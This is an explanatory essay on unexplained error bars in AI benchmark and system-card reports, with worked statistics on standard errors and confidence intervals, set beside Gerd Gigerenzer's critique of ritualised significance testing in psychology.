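# Unexplained error bars in AI evaluation reports and Gigerenzer's critique of statistical rituals

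## How an AI evaluation produces a score and an error bar

An AI evaluation tests a model by giving it a set of questions or tasks and grading its responses. The evaluator publishes the result as a number. Companies, regulators and researchers use these numbers to judge how capable a model is, how safely it behaves and whether it improves on its predecessor. Many of the numbers have an error bar, a line on a chart or a ± figure that shows how uncertain the score is. Readers often cannot tell how many questions the error bar is based on, how the evaluator computed it or what it represents. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has criticised a similar habit in the sciences, where researchers carry out a statistical procedure without the judgment it requires.

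### Benchmarks and system cards

A benchmark is a set of questions and a rule for grading the answers. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of academic subjects. FrontierSWE v2 has only 34, each a large engineering or research job, such as rewriting a physics program in another programming language. The strongest models often work on one of these jobs for close to 20 hours. For statistical purposes, such a job counts as one question, the same as a one-line quiz item.

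A trial is one attempt by a model at one question, and a question may get several trials. Each trial is graded, and the score is the average of the grades. If the grades are pass or fail, the score is the percentage of passes. Other benchmarks, such as FrontierSWE, give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1.

Both benchmarks appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model that reports its capability and safety evaluations and explains why the developer decided to release it. OpenAI also publishes system cards. Before it released its Astra model in 2026, it said that the system card would include the results of its safety, security and alignment tests at launch.

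A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how many programming tasks it completes. A safety evaluation measures whether the model behaves acceptably and whether its safeguards hold. In one of Anthropic's safety evaluations, the model receives harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the score is the percentage of requests to which it responds without assisting the harm. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73%) without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product normally adds. Anthropic does not explain the ± beside the table, and it refers readers to the card for an earlier model for its methods. The two kinds of evaluation overlap when a capability is itself dangerous. For example, Anthropic tests its models on virology tasks relevant to biological weapons, where a high score is a reason for more safeguards.

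### Why a score is an estimate

A model that passes 256 of 400 questions scores 64%. This figure is exact for that test, but it is an estimate of how the model would do if tested again, because both the model's answers and the questions may change.

A language model can answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time, because it normally picks each next word partly at random, according to probabilities it computes. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026), a review of research, lists the hardware, the environment in which the model works, and the evaluation procedure itself as further sources of variation. The evaluation procedure matters when a second AI model grades the answers, because its grades can vary too. Run-to-run noise is the resulting variation in a model's score when it repeats the same questions.

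Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a benchmark of 66 command-line tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 42.0% on it in Anthropic's own runs and 44.5% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's runs and 51.8% on the leaderboard. Anthropic regards these gaps as noise, although it also thinks the choice of computing environment may still affect a few tasks.

The second source of uncertainty is the choice of questions. If a benchmark had used a different 400 questions of the same kind, the model would probably have scored a little higher or lower, even if it answered every question the same way each time. This variation is called question-sampling noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) accounts for it by assuming that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Miller, who works at Anthropic, argues that this assumption lets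 an evaluator study the underlying skill instead of the particular questions in the benchmark.

The assumption that a benchmark's tasks are a random draw from a larger pool fits some benchmarks better than others. ArXivMath, a mathematics benchmark, takes new problems each month from the abstracts of recent research papers. The 49 problems in its June 2026 set belong to an easily described population, the sort of problems that July's papers will supply. People chose the 34 jobs in FrontierSWE deliberately, and it is hard to describe a larger pool from which they could be a random draw. Statistical formulas still produce an error bar in such a case, but it does not account for the possibility that the selection favours one kind of task.

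### Two targets

A single score can thus estimate two different things. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name both in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a paper they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards. Benchmark accuracy is the model's average performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its average performance on all questions similar to them.

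For benchmark accuracy, the list of questions is fixed, so only run-to-run noise matters. An engineer checking whether last night's update made a model worse at a standard set of 400 tasks wants this measure. Generalized accuracy is also subject to question-sampling noise, so its error bar is normally wider. It is the natural target for most public claims, such as the claim that a model is good at physics, and for safety evaluations, because people who misuse a model won't limit themselves to the requests on the evaluator's list.

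Neither target is always the right one. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, leaves the choice to evaluators and asks them to state it. The right error bar depends on the target, so a reader who doesn't know the target can't tell whether the error bar is right.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Most error bars are based on three quantities. The first, the standard deviation, measures how far individual results typically are from their average. It is calculated by squaring each result's distance from the average, averaging the squares, and taking the square root.

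On a pass/fail benchmark with one trial per question, each pass counts as 1 and each failure as 0, so the average score is the share of passes, p. Each pass lies 1 − p above this average and each failure lies p below it. The average squared distance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). If p = 0.64, this is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.48, or 48 percentage points. The standard deviation is large because every result is either 0 or 100%, and it stays about the same however many questions the benchmark has.

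The standard error describes the score as a whole. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, over repeated samples. Lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel when an evaluator averages many of them, and for independent questions the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n, the number of questions. For a pass/fail score this gives

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

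For 64% on 400 questions, the standard error is 0.48/20 = 0.024, or 2.4 points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range made by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped curve, whatever the individual results look like. About 95% of such a curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here that is 64% ± 4.7 points, or roughly 59.3% to 68.7%. Any one interval either contains the true value or misses it, so the 95% refers to how often the method succeeds over many samples.

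Because of the square root, an evaluator needs four times as many questions to halve the standard error. The table applies the formula to a score of 64% on benchmarks of different sizes, from the 34 questions of FrontierSWE to the 2,500 of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Questions (n) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 8.2 points | ±16.1 points |
| 100 | 4.8 points | ±9.4 points |
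| 400 | 2.4 points | ±4.7 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 points | ±1.9 points |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the bell curve is a less accurate approximation when n is small. FrontierSWE gives partial credit, which usually makes results less spread out than passes and failures with the same average. Miller notes that the pass/fail formula then tends to give too wide a bar. The formula also assumes that questions are independent, so it needs correcting when several questions concern the same text, or when an evaluator counts repeated trials of one question as separate questions.

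### One score, two error bars

The standard error of 2.4 points in the example is for generalized accuracy. The standard error for benchmark accuracy can be very different for the same 256 passes out of 400, depending on how the model arrives at them.

If a model always passes the same 256 questions and always fails the other 144, repeating the benchmark gives 64% every time. There is no run-to-run noise, so the standard error for benchmark accuracy is zero, and all of the 2.4 points come from the choice of questions. If a model instead has a 64% chance of passing each question, the choice of questions makes no difference. All of the 2.4 points are then run-to-run noise, so the standard error is 2.4 points for both targets.

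Real models fall somewhere in between. Miller splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's inconsistency on each question. Suppose a model passes half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 38% of the time, which again averages 64%. The standard error for benchmark accuracy, which includes only the inconsistency, is 2.0 points. The standard error for generalized accuracy, which includes both parts, is 2.4 points.

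With one trial per question, an evaluator cannot distinguish these models. Each could produce the same 256 passes and 144 failures, for which the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of 2.4 points. Only repeated trials of the same questions would show how much of the uncertainty is run-to-run noise.

Keller and colleagues examined the consequences using data from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the simple formula gave valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, it gave much wider intervals than a method suited to that target. An evaluator who used the simple formula for benchmark accuracy would therefore have overstated the uncertainty.

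The choice of target can also change the result of a comparison. According to NIST, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The evaluator then has good evidence that one model does better on the benchmark's questions, but too little evidence that it would do better on similar questions.

Even for the same target quantity, the width of the error bar depends on the method. For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues obtained narrower intervals by running several trials of each question, and still narrower ones by fitting a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. However, the statistical model rests on additional assumptions about the benchmark, which may be wrong. All three methods gave similar scores, so a reader who saw only the scores and error bars could not tell which method was used.

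Guidance on what to disclose is recent. Miller recommends that evaluators print the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a tutorial for researchers, warns that weak statistics may lead to over-confidence in results. They can also make results look less certain than they are. Miller checked the confidence intervals that Meta published for its Llama 3 models and found that some were probably too narrow and others too wide.

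Suppose a system card lists one model at 64% ± 2.4 and another at 69% ± 2.4. It does not give the number of questions, the method used to compute the error bars, or whether the ± is a standard error or a 95% confidence interval. What can a reader still conclude about the two models?

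## Gigerenzer's account of statistical rituals

Psychology journals published unexplained error bars long before AI system cards existed. *Mindless statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2004) reports that in the early 1990s, only 8% of the articles in *Memory & Cognition* had error bars or confidence intervals, and in half of those it was unclear what the bars represented. The essay is mainly about a related habit, the routine use of significance tests. Gigerenzer, who worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, argues that social scientists had largely stopped choosing statistical methods to suit their problems, and that they used one procedure every time, with most of them misunderstanding its result.

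### The null ritual

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption such as "this treatment has no effect" that the data may lead a researcher to reject. The researcher then computes a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. In an example from Gigerenzer's *Statistical Rituals* (2018), a die shows a six twice in a row. If the die is fair, the probability of this is 1/36, so the p-value is about 0.03. Many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

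Gigerenzer's name for the usual way of doing this is the null ritual. It has three steps:

1. Set up a null hypothesis of no difference or no correlation, and don't say what your own hypothesis predicts.
2. Reject the null hypothesis if the result is significant at the 5% level, and then accept your own hypothesis. Round the p-value up to the next conventional level and report it as p < 0.05, p < 0.01 or p < 0.001.
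3. Do this every time.

Gigerenzer means "every time" literally. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) describes a student whose experimental and control groups had exactly the same average. He thought that just saying this would be unscientific, so he ran a significance test and reported in his thesis that the averages did not differ significantly.

Researchers who leave their own hypothesis vague can reach the wrong conclusion. In a 1978 experiment, Anderson and Cuneo asked five- and six-year-olds to rate the joint area of two rectangles, to find out whether young children add height and width or multiply them. They treated adding as the null hypothesis and didn't work out what ratings multiplying would predict. When they found no significant departure from adding, they concluded that children add. Gigerenzer and colleagues later plotted both predictions beside the data,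 and the data were closer to multiplying. The children's ratings varied so much that the tests had less than a 10% chance of detecting multiplication if the children were using it.

With a very large sample, by contrast, almost any guess can succeed. The psychologist Niels Waller had personality questionnaire responses from more than 81,000 people. For each of 511 items, a computer guessed at random whether men or women would score higher. For 46% of the items, the difference was significant in the guessed direction. Gigerenzer concludes that a large sample and a low p-value are worth little by themselves, because some small difference exists between almost any two natural groups. A reader also needs to know how big the difference is.

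### Fisher against Neyman and Pearson

Researchers often attribute the null ritual to Ronald Fisher, the statistician who popularized null hypothesis tests. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a rival theory. Gigerenzer argues that all three would have rejected the ritual, though for different reasons.

| | Null ritual | Fisher, in the 1950s | Neyman and Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | One, always "no difference" | One, chosen for the problem | Two or more, stated precisely |
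| Threshold | 5% by convention | None; report the exact p-value | Chosen beforehand from the costs of errors |
| Outcome | Accept or reject | Information for other researchers | A decision about how to act |
| When to use it | Always | When little is known about the problem | When the alternatives and costs are clear |

Fisher used "null hypothesis" to mean any hypothesis a researcher wanted to try to nullify, such as that a treatment reduces smoking by five cigarettes a day. He wanted researchers to publish the exact p-value without a verdict, and he thought null hypothesis tests were suitable only for problems they knew little about. In 1956 he wrote that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for all occasions.

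Fisher had earlier held a different view. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), he called 5% a "usual and convenient" standard and said that experimenters were prepared to ignore results that fell short of it. Gigerenzer acknowledges that Fisher himself may have contributed to the confusion. *Surrogate Science* (Gigerenzer and Marewski, 2014) suggests that Fisher used 5% and 1% because he had tables only for those levels. His enemy Karl Pearson, Egon's father, had refused to give him any others.

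Neyman and Pearson objected that researchers who test only one hypothesis cannot measure how often they miss a real effect. They added a second hypothesis and distinguished two errors. A false alarm, or Type I error, is rejecting the first hypothesis when it is true, and alpha is the long-run rate of this error. A miss, or Type II error, is keeping the first hypothesis when the second is true, and beta is its rate. The power of a test is 1 − beta, the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The researcher must choose alpha, beta and the sample size before collecting data, by weighing the harm from each error against the effort of collecting a larger sample.

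Gigerenzer's example is a manufacturer of metal plates for medical instruments. An average diameter of 8 mm is ideal, and 10 mm would endanger patients. A false alarm stops production for nothing, while a miss may injure someone, so the manufacturer tolerates false alarms on 10% of the days when nothing is wrong but misses on only 0.1% of the days when the plates are dangerous. (*Mindless statistics* attaches the two rates to the opposite errors in one sentence, but then says that she must expect a false alarm on one normal day in ten.)

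These rates determine how many plates she must measure. Suppose the diameters of individual plates have a standard deviation of 2 mm. On a bell curve, 10% of results lie more than 1.28 standard errors above the centre, and 0.1% lie more than 3.09 standard errors below it. The gap between 8 mm and 10 mm must therefore be at least 1.28 + 3.09 = 4.37 standard errors wide:

n = (4.37 × 2 / (10 − 8))² ≈ 19.1

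She needs 20 plates a day, and she stops production if their average exceeds about 8.57 mm. If she used the conventional 5% level instead, she would stop only above 8.74 mm. This would halve her false alarms but raise the chance of a miss from 0.07% to 0.23%, more than twice what she was willing to accept. The conventional level gives her a worse test because it is set without considering the consequences of each error.

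When the manufacturer stops production, she acts as if the plates were dangerous, whether or not she believes they are. Fisher thought this approach was reasonable in a factory but wrong in science, where researchers do not repeat one experiment indefinitely and should not trade off truth against cost. He called Neyman's position "childish", and Neyman replied that some of Fisher's tests were "worse than useless". Each accused the other of encouraging mechanical inference, which both opposed.

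### An inconsistent hybrid

The null ritual takes its single hypothesis from Fisher and its yes-or-no decision from Neyman and Pearson, but it leaves out the judgment that each theory required. Fisher expected researchers to choose a suitable null hypothesis, and Neyman and Pearson expected them to balance the risks of false positives and false negatives. The rule that researchers should always use the same procedure comes from neither Fisher nor Neyman and Pearson.

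Gigerenzer calls this hybrid inconsistent because a p-value and an alpha level are different kinds of quantity. A p-value describes the data, so a researcher can know it only after the experiment, whereas alpha describes the test and the researcher must choose it beforehand. Suppose a researcher gets p = 0.006 and reports p < 0.01, but would have reported p < 0.05 if the result had been 0.03. The published figure looks like an alpha level, but it isn't one because the researcher chose it after seeing the data. It also hides the exact p-value, which Fisher wanted researchers to report.

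According to Gigerenzer, the hybrid was created by writers of statistics textbooks for psychology and education, most of whom were not statisticians. They learned Fisher's ideas first and Neyman and Pearson's later, particularly after the Second World War. Most of them merged the two and presented the result as statistics itself, without naming the people who had disagreed. By the mid-1950s, more than 80% of articles in four leading psychology journals reported significance tests.

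Commercial pressure helped keep alternatives out of textbooks. One successful textbook author deleted a chapter on Bayesian statistics, which computes the probability of a hypothesis, and the only sentence that mentioned a development from Fisher to Neyman and Pearson. When Gigerenzer asked why, the author said that he was a Bayesian at heart but that his publisher wanted a cookbook with a single recipe.

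### Four marks of a ritual

Gigerenzer takes the word "ritual" seriously. Drawing on a 1994 study of rituals and obsessive-compulsive disorder by Dulaney and Fiske, he lists four features of social rituals and finds all of them in the use of significance tests:

- **Repetition.** Researchers perform the same action again and again. In 2012, articles in the *Academy of Management Journal* contained an average of 99 p-values each, by Gigerenzer and Marewski's estimate.
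- **A special number or colour.** Here it is 5%. In brain imaging, coloured areas on a scan play the same part.
- **Fear of sanctions.** Researchers expect editors or supervisors to punish them if they leave the test out. In 1962, the editor of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology* declared a "strong reluctance" to publish results that were not significant at the 1% level.
- **Wishful thinking.** Researchers believe that the p-value tells them what they want to know, and this belief blocks their judgment.

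Like the null ritual, a pilot's checklist involves repetition, exact numbers and penalties for skipping it, but it prevents accidents. If researchers understood what a p-value means, the null ritual might be merely a dull convention. Gigerenzer's argument therefore depends mainly on the wishful thinking, as would any attempt to apply it to AI evaluations.

### What people think p = 0.01 means

Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, tested that understanding with a questionnaire that the psychologist Michael Oakes had used in Britain. They gave it to 113 people at six German universities: 44 psychology students who had passed at least one statistics course, 39 lecturers and professors who did not teach statistics, and 30 people who did. The questionnaire described an experiment that found a significant difference between a treatment group and a control group (p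 = 0.01). Participants had to mark six statements about this result as true or false. All six were false, and the instructions warned that this was possible.

| False statement | Students | Lecturers and professors | Statistics teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The null hypothesis is absolutely disproved | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| The probability that the null hypothesis is true is known | 32% | 26% | 17% |
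| The experimental hypothesis is absolutely proved | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| The probability that the experimental hypothesis is true can be deduced | 59% | 33% | 33% |
| The probability that rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake is known | 68% | 67% | 73% |
| Repeated experiments would be significant 99% of the time | 41% | 49% | 37% |
| **Believed at least one** | **100%** | **90%** | **80%** |

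In most of these errors, people confuse the probability of the data given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Gigerenzer and colleagues use an HIV test to show how much the two can differ. In their example, one person in 10,000 has the virus. The test almost always detects an infection, and it gives a false positive for one uninfected person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, about one infected and one uninfected person will therefore test positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 50% chance of being infected. If the null hypothesis is "not infected", the p-value of a positive result is 0.0001.

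The most popular statement, about the probability that a rejection is mistaken, contains the same confusion. Rejecting a null hypothesis is a mistake only if the hypothesis is true, and in the HIV example the chance of that is one half. Some of the teachers who marked the statement true may have been thinking of alpha. A 5% alpha level limits how often a researcher rejects a null hypothesis when it is true, which is easy to confuse with how often rejections are wrong.

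Gigerenzer uses the term "replication delusion" for the belief that a p-value of 0.03 means 97% of repeated experiments would give the same result. Rolling two sixes in a row with a fair die has a p-value of about 0.03, but nobody would expect two sixes in 97% of further attempts. In his 2018 paper, Gigerenzer combined studies of 839 academic psychologists and 991 students. He found the delusion in 20% of the academics who taught statistics or methodology, 39% of the other academics and 66% of the students. The student figure combines two kinds of error, because 947 of the 991 students were asked about confidence intervals instead of p-values. Some of the surveys of academics had response rates of 7% to 10%. If people who knew more statistics were more willing to answer, as Gigerenzer suspects, the true figures for academics are higher.

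He points out that all six statements make a p-value seem more informative than it is, and sees this as a sign of wishful thinking. The questionnaire can't establish that, because it contained no false statements that made a p-value seem less informative than it is, so even a confused participant could err only in the direction Gigerenzer predicts. The results are much better evidence that misunderstanding was common, even among people who taught the subject. The misunderstanding seems to have lasted. According to *The meaning of ‘statistical significance’ and of p-values*, a summary of a 2019 paper by Cassidy and colleagues, most psychology textbooks, instructors and students still misinterpreted significance.

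### An editor who asked for error bars

Geoffrey Loftus, who edited *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997, tried to change what psychologists reported. He asked authors not to calculate p-values mindlessly. By default, they should present their data in a figure showing averages with standard errors or, where appropriate, standard deviations. Gigerenzer describes what happened to the journal's articles:

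| Period | Had error bars or confidence intervals | Relied only on the null ritual |
|---|---|---|
| Before Loftus | 8% | 53% |
| Under Loftus | 45% | 32% |
| Under the next editor | 27% | About half, and 55% in 2000 |

The proportion of unclear error bars fell under Loftus and rose again after he left. Most authors who added error bars also kept their significance tests. Only 6% of articles during his editorship did what he had asked and left the tests out.

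Loftus told Gigerenzer that many researchers insisted on their p-values and became anxious at the thought of giving them up. Some confused standard errors with standard deviations, and many did not know how to get a confidence interval from their software. Loftus estimated that he had requested about 300 confidence intervals and computed about 100 of them himself, so error bars could appear in a journal without the researchers knowing how to calculate them.

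Elsewhere, reform lasted longer. The epidemiologist Ken Rothman founded the journal *Epidemiology* in 1990 and published no p-values during his decade as editor. The journal flourished, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *There's Life Beyond .05*. Medical journals began to expect confidence intervals in the 1980s, according to the same article. Most empirical papers in medicine now report them, but researchers usually still interpret their results by whether they are significant. In psychology, a survey of ten leading journals from 1998 to 2006 found that researchers still relied on null hypothesis tests, although the association's *Statistical Reform in Psychology* took the survey's results as a sign that reform might be starting to work.

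### A toolbox and no universal method

Gigerenzer's remedy is to teach statistics as a toolbox from which researchers choose methods to suit the problem. He puts good descriptive statistics first and considers them "necessary and mostly sufficient". They summarise the researcher's data with averages, measures of spread and clear graphs. He counts missing and unclear error bars as failures of description, so a researcher who leaves out significance tests still has to explain the error bars.

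Gigerenzer puts description first partly because psychologists rarely draw a random sample from a defined population. Without one, nobody knows which population a significant result applies to. FrontierSWE has the same problem because its 34 jobs were picked by hand. Describing a model's results on those jobs avoids the problem.

The other tools suit narrower purposes. Fisher's test is for new problems where a researcher cannot yet state a precise alternative hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson's method is for choosing between two definite hypotheses, especially when the same decision comes up repeatedly, as for the manufacturer of metal plates. Bayes' rule is for cases like the HIV test, where good data show how common the condition is. It is the only one of the three that gives the probability of a hypothesis.

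In *Surrogate Science*, Gigerenzer and Marewski warn that any of these tools can become a new ritual. They argue that no universal method of scientific inference exists, and that people who want one settle for a substitute, such as a significant p-value. Confidence intervals can also become a substitute. Gigerenzer and Marewski describe a manuscript one of them reviewed, which reported 57 participants and gave a 95% confidence interval of 47.3 to 66.7 for that number. The researchers knew exactly how many people had taken part, so there was nothing to estimate.

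Gigerenzer and Marewski have the same worry about Bayesian statistics. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, and some researchers interpret it with a fixed scale on which a value above 100 is "decisive". They could end up using 100 as a routine cutoff, as others use the 5% significance level. On this view, replacing p-values with Bayes factors or error bars does little good if researchers still apply the method automatically.

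In 2018, Gigerenzer proposed stricter rules for journals. Editors should refuse manuscripts that describe results as "significant" or "not significant", and any p-values should be exact. Editors should also require researchers to separate searching for hypotheses from testing them, and to test each new hypothesis against its best competitors. These rules are also fixed, but they let researchers decide which method fits the problem.

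### Misuse, incentives and Gigerenzer's replies

Defenders of significance tests say that misuse is no reason to reject them. Siu Chow, who wrote a book defending the tests, argued that researchers should keep using the conventional 5% level to interpret them. Morrison and Weaver, in *Exactly how many p values is a picture worth?*, a response to Loftus, agreed that figures with error bars are useful but thought the figures should supplement the tests. They pointed out that when the same people take part under several conditions, no single standard error is right for every comparison, so one set of bars cannot show which averages differ. This strong objection to relying on bars alone also applies when AI models answer the same questions.

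*What can psychology's statistics reformers learn from the error-statistical perspective?* (2020) draws on a philosophy of statistics that is more favourable to testing. It challenges the "new statistics", a movement to replace null hypothesis tests with confidence intervals, effect sizes, and meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies.

Gigerenzer accepts part of this defence. In *Scientific Inference Via Statistical Rituals*, he writes that the problem is "not statistics, but its mistaken use as an automatic inference machine", and he keeps Fisher's test in his toolbox. But he does not accept that the null ritual would be sound if people understood p-values. He thinks the misunderstandings sustain the ritual, because researchers who knew how little they can infer from a p-value would lose interest in getting a small one. He also rejects Chow's claim that Fisher, Neyman and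 both Pearsons favoured the same procedure.

Other critics of current practice blame incentives. Universities reward researchers for publishing, and journals prefer significant results, so researchers produce them by whatever means work. Gigerenzer agrees that these incentives exist and presents his own explanation as a complement. He argues that incentives alone would not make researchers misunderstand p-values, because a researcher can cynically pursue small p-values and still know what they mean. But a researcher who needs only a small p-value to get published has little reason to learn what it means, so the misunderstanding fits both explanations.

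His argument from statistical power is better. Researchers who want significant results should design experiments that are likely to produce them. In 1962, Jacob Cohen found that the median study in a leading psychology journal had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer checked the same journal about 25 years later, the figure was 37%, and only 2 of 64 articles mentioned power at all. Such low power looks more like neglect than strategy. Gigerenzer concedes an exception for small effects, where several low-powered studies can offer a better chance of at least one significant result than a single high-powered study.

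Gigerenzer also cites Loftus, who removed the incentive at his own journal and still met resistance. But researchers who submitted there also had to publish in other journals, where the old expectations remained. Exclusive reliance on the null ritual fell from 53% to 32% under Loftus and rose again afterwards, which suggests that an editor's demands matter a good deal. The two explanations overlap, since fear of sanctions is one of Gigerenzer's four marks of a ritual.

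The incentives also need explaining, since editors and universities could have rewarded replication, precise measurement or experiments that decide between competing theories. According to Gigerenzer, they chose significance because they, too, believed in the ritual and took a significant result as a sign of good science.

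## What an error bar can stand for

Error bars have no standard meaning. Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, examined four years of papers from a conference on information visualization. Of the 46 papers that displayed averages, 36 used error bars, and 22 of those left them unlabelled. The labelled bars stood for six different quantities. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, cite a review of articles in *Nature Methods* from 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations, and only one bar showed a 95% confidence interval.

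### Five kinds of error bar

In an AI evaluation, the ± beside a score could plausibly be any of five things. One is the standard deviation across runs. Suppose an evaluator runs a 100-question benchmark five times, and the model scores 56%, 59%, 59%, 63% and 63%. The average is 60%, and the sample standard deviation (using the usual n − 1 divisor, here four) is 3 points. If the report prints 60% ± 3, the 3 describes how far a single run typically lands from the average.

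The ±3 is the standard deviation between runs, not the uncertainty of the 60% average. Averaging five runs cancels some of the noise, so the standard error for benchmark accuracy is only 3/√5, or 1.3 points. For generalized accuracy, however, ±3 is too small, because all five runs used the same questions. The pass/fail formula gives a variance of 24 squared points for one run of 100 questions. Run-to-run noise accounts for 3² = 9 of this, and the choice of questions for the other 15. Averaging five runs cuts the 9 to 1.8 but leaves the 15 unchanged, so the standard error is √16.8, or 4.1 points.

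A range runs from the lowest result to the highest, here from 56% to 63%. It describes the five runs without any assumptions, but it has no stated chance of containing the true average or a future score. It also tends to widen with more runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs span about 7 points on average and twenty runs span about 11. A standard error shrinks with more runs, so a reader who mistakes a range for a standard error will think the evaluation with more runs is less certain.

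A bar of one standard error on each side of the score contains the true value in about 68% of repeated samples. A 95% confidence interval, which is 1.96 times as wide, contains it in 95% of them. A reader who mistakes a standard error for a 95% interval sees about half the real width. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that this makes readers overconfident, because they treat a bar as nearly certain to contain the true value. Arawjo wants developers to draw 95% intervals and label them. This is compatible with Miller's advice to print the standard error beside each score, since Arawjo objects only to standard errors drawn as bars. Arawjo also notes that doubling a standard error is a poor substitute for a proper interval when a benchmark has fewer than about 30 questions.

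A 95% confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average score, not the range in which 95% of future runs will land. It accounts only for the sources of noise that the evaluator included in the calculation. If some answers leaked into the model's training data, the interval can be narrow and in the wrong place.

The fifth possibility is a Bayesian credible interval. To compute one, an evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each true score was before the test, and updates it with the results. A 95% credible interval then contains the true score with 95% probability, provided that the prior and the statistical model are right. Suppose a model passes 160 of 267 questions. With a flat prior, which treats every score from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the credible interval is 53.9% to 65.6%. An evaluator who gives results from the model's predecessor,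 say 70 passes out of 100, the same weight as new data gets 57.7% to 67.6%. Both are valid 95% credible intervals, so a reader needs to know the prior as well as the percentage.

### A score of 60% ± 3

Now suppose a report gives a pass/fail score as 60% ± 3, with no label and no number of questions. The formula for the standard error, turned round, gives the number of questions:

n = p(1 − p) / (standard error)²

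If the 3 points are one standard error, the sample size is 0.24/0.03², or about 267. If they are half the width of a 95% interval, the standard error is 3/1.96 = 1.53 points and the sample size is about 1,024.

| Meaning of ± 3 | Number of questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | About 267 | 54.1% to 65.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | About 1,024 | 57% to 63% |
| 95% credible interval, flat prior | About 1,020 | 57% to 63% |
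| Standard deviation across runs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Half the range of several runs | Unknown | Unknown |

A company that needs a model with a true pass rate of at least 55% has to know what the error bar shows, because the whole 95% interval lies above 55% with 1,024 questions but not with 267. A reader who mistakes a standard error for a 95% interval will be too confident, while one who mistakes a 95% interval for a standard error will double it and be too cautious.

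If the 3 points are the spread of repeated runs, a reader cannot work out n, because the spread also depends on how consistent the model is. A fairly consistent model on 100 questions, as in the example above, and a more erratic one on 200 can both produce a 3-point spread. The reader can infer only an upper limit of about 267 questions, which is reached when the model has the same 60% chance of answering each question correctly.

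If a report gives either the number of questions or the meaning of the bar, a reader can work out the other. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions, one standard error is 1.5 points, so ±3 must be a 95% interval. If it has 250, one standard error is 3.1 points, so ±3 must be a standard error. This works even if the ±3 is rounded. The unrounded figure could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, which implies 196 to 384 questions for a standard error and 753 to 1,475 for a 95% interval, and the two ranges do not overlap. The size of a well-known benchmark is usually public, so readers can often work out what an unlabelled bar means, provided that the evaluator used every question. If the benchmark is unpublished and the report leaves out both facts, readers cannot work out either.

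This arithmetic works only if the simple pass/fail formula applies and the evaluator used it. If the evaluation involves partial credit, repeated trials or groups of related questions, a reader needs to know the method as well as both facts.

### How people read a labelled interval

A label helps only readers who know what it means. *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) adapted the questionnaire that Haller and Krauss had used for p-values. In the new version, a professor runs an experiment and reports a 95% confidence interval for the mean, from 0.1 to 0.4. Participants again judged six statements, all of them false.

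The table shows how many people in each group marked each statement as true. The researchers were doctoral students and faculty in psychology at three Dutch universities. At two of them, Hoekstra and colleagues went from office to office and almost nobody refused, so this survey did not have the low response rate of some that Gigerenzer combined.

| False statement | First-year students (442) | Master's students (34) | Researchers (118) |
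|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean is above 0 with at least 95% probability | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The true mean is 0 with less than 5% probability | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The null hypothesis of a zero mean is probably wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In repeated experiments, it would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 79% | 58% |
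| **Average number believed** | **3.51** | **3.24** | **3.45** |

The last statement wrongly treats the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 as fixed and the true mean as varying. Each repetition of the experiment would produce a new interval, and about 95% of those intervals would contain the true mean, which does not change.

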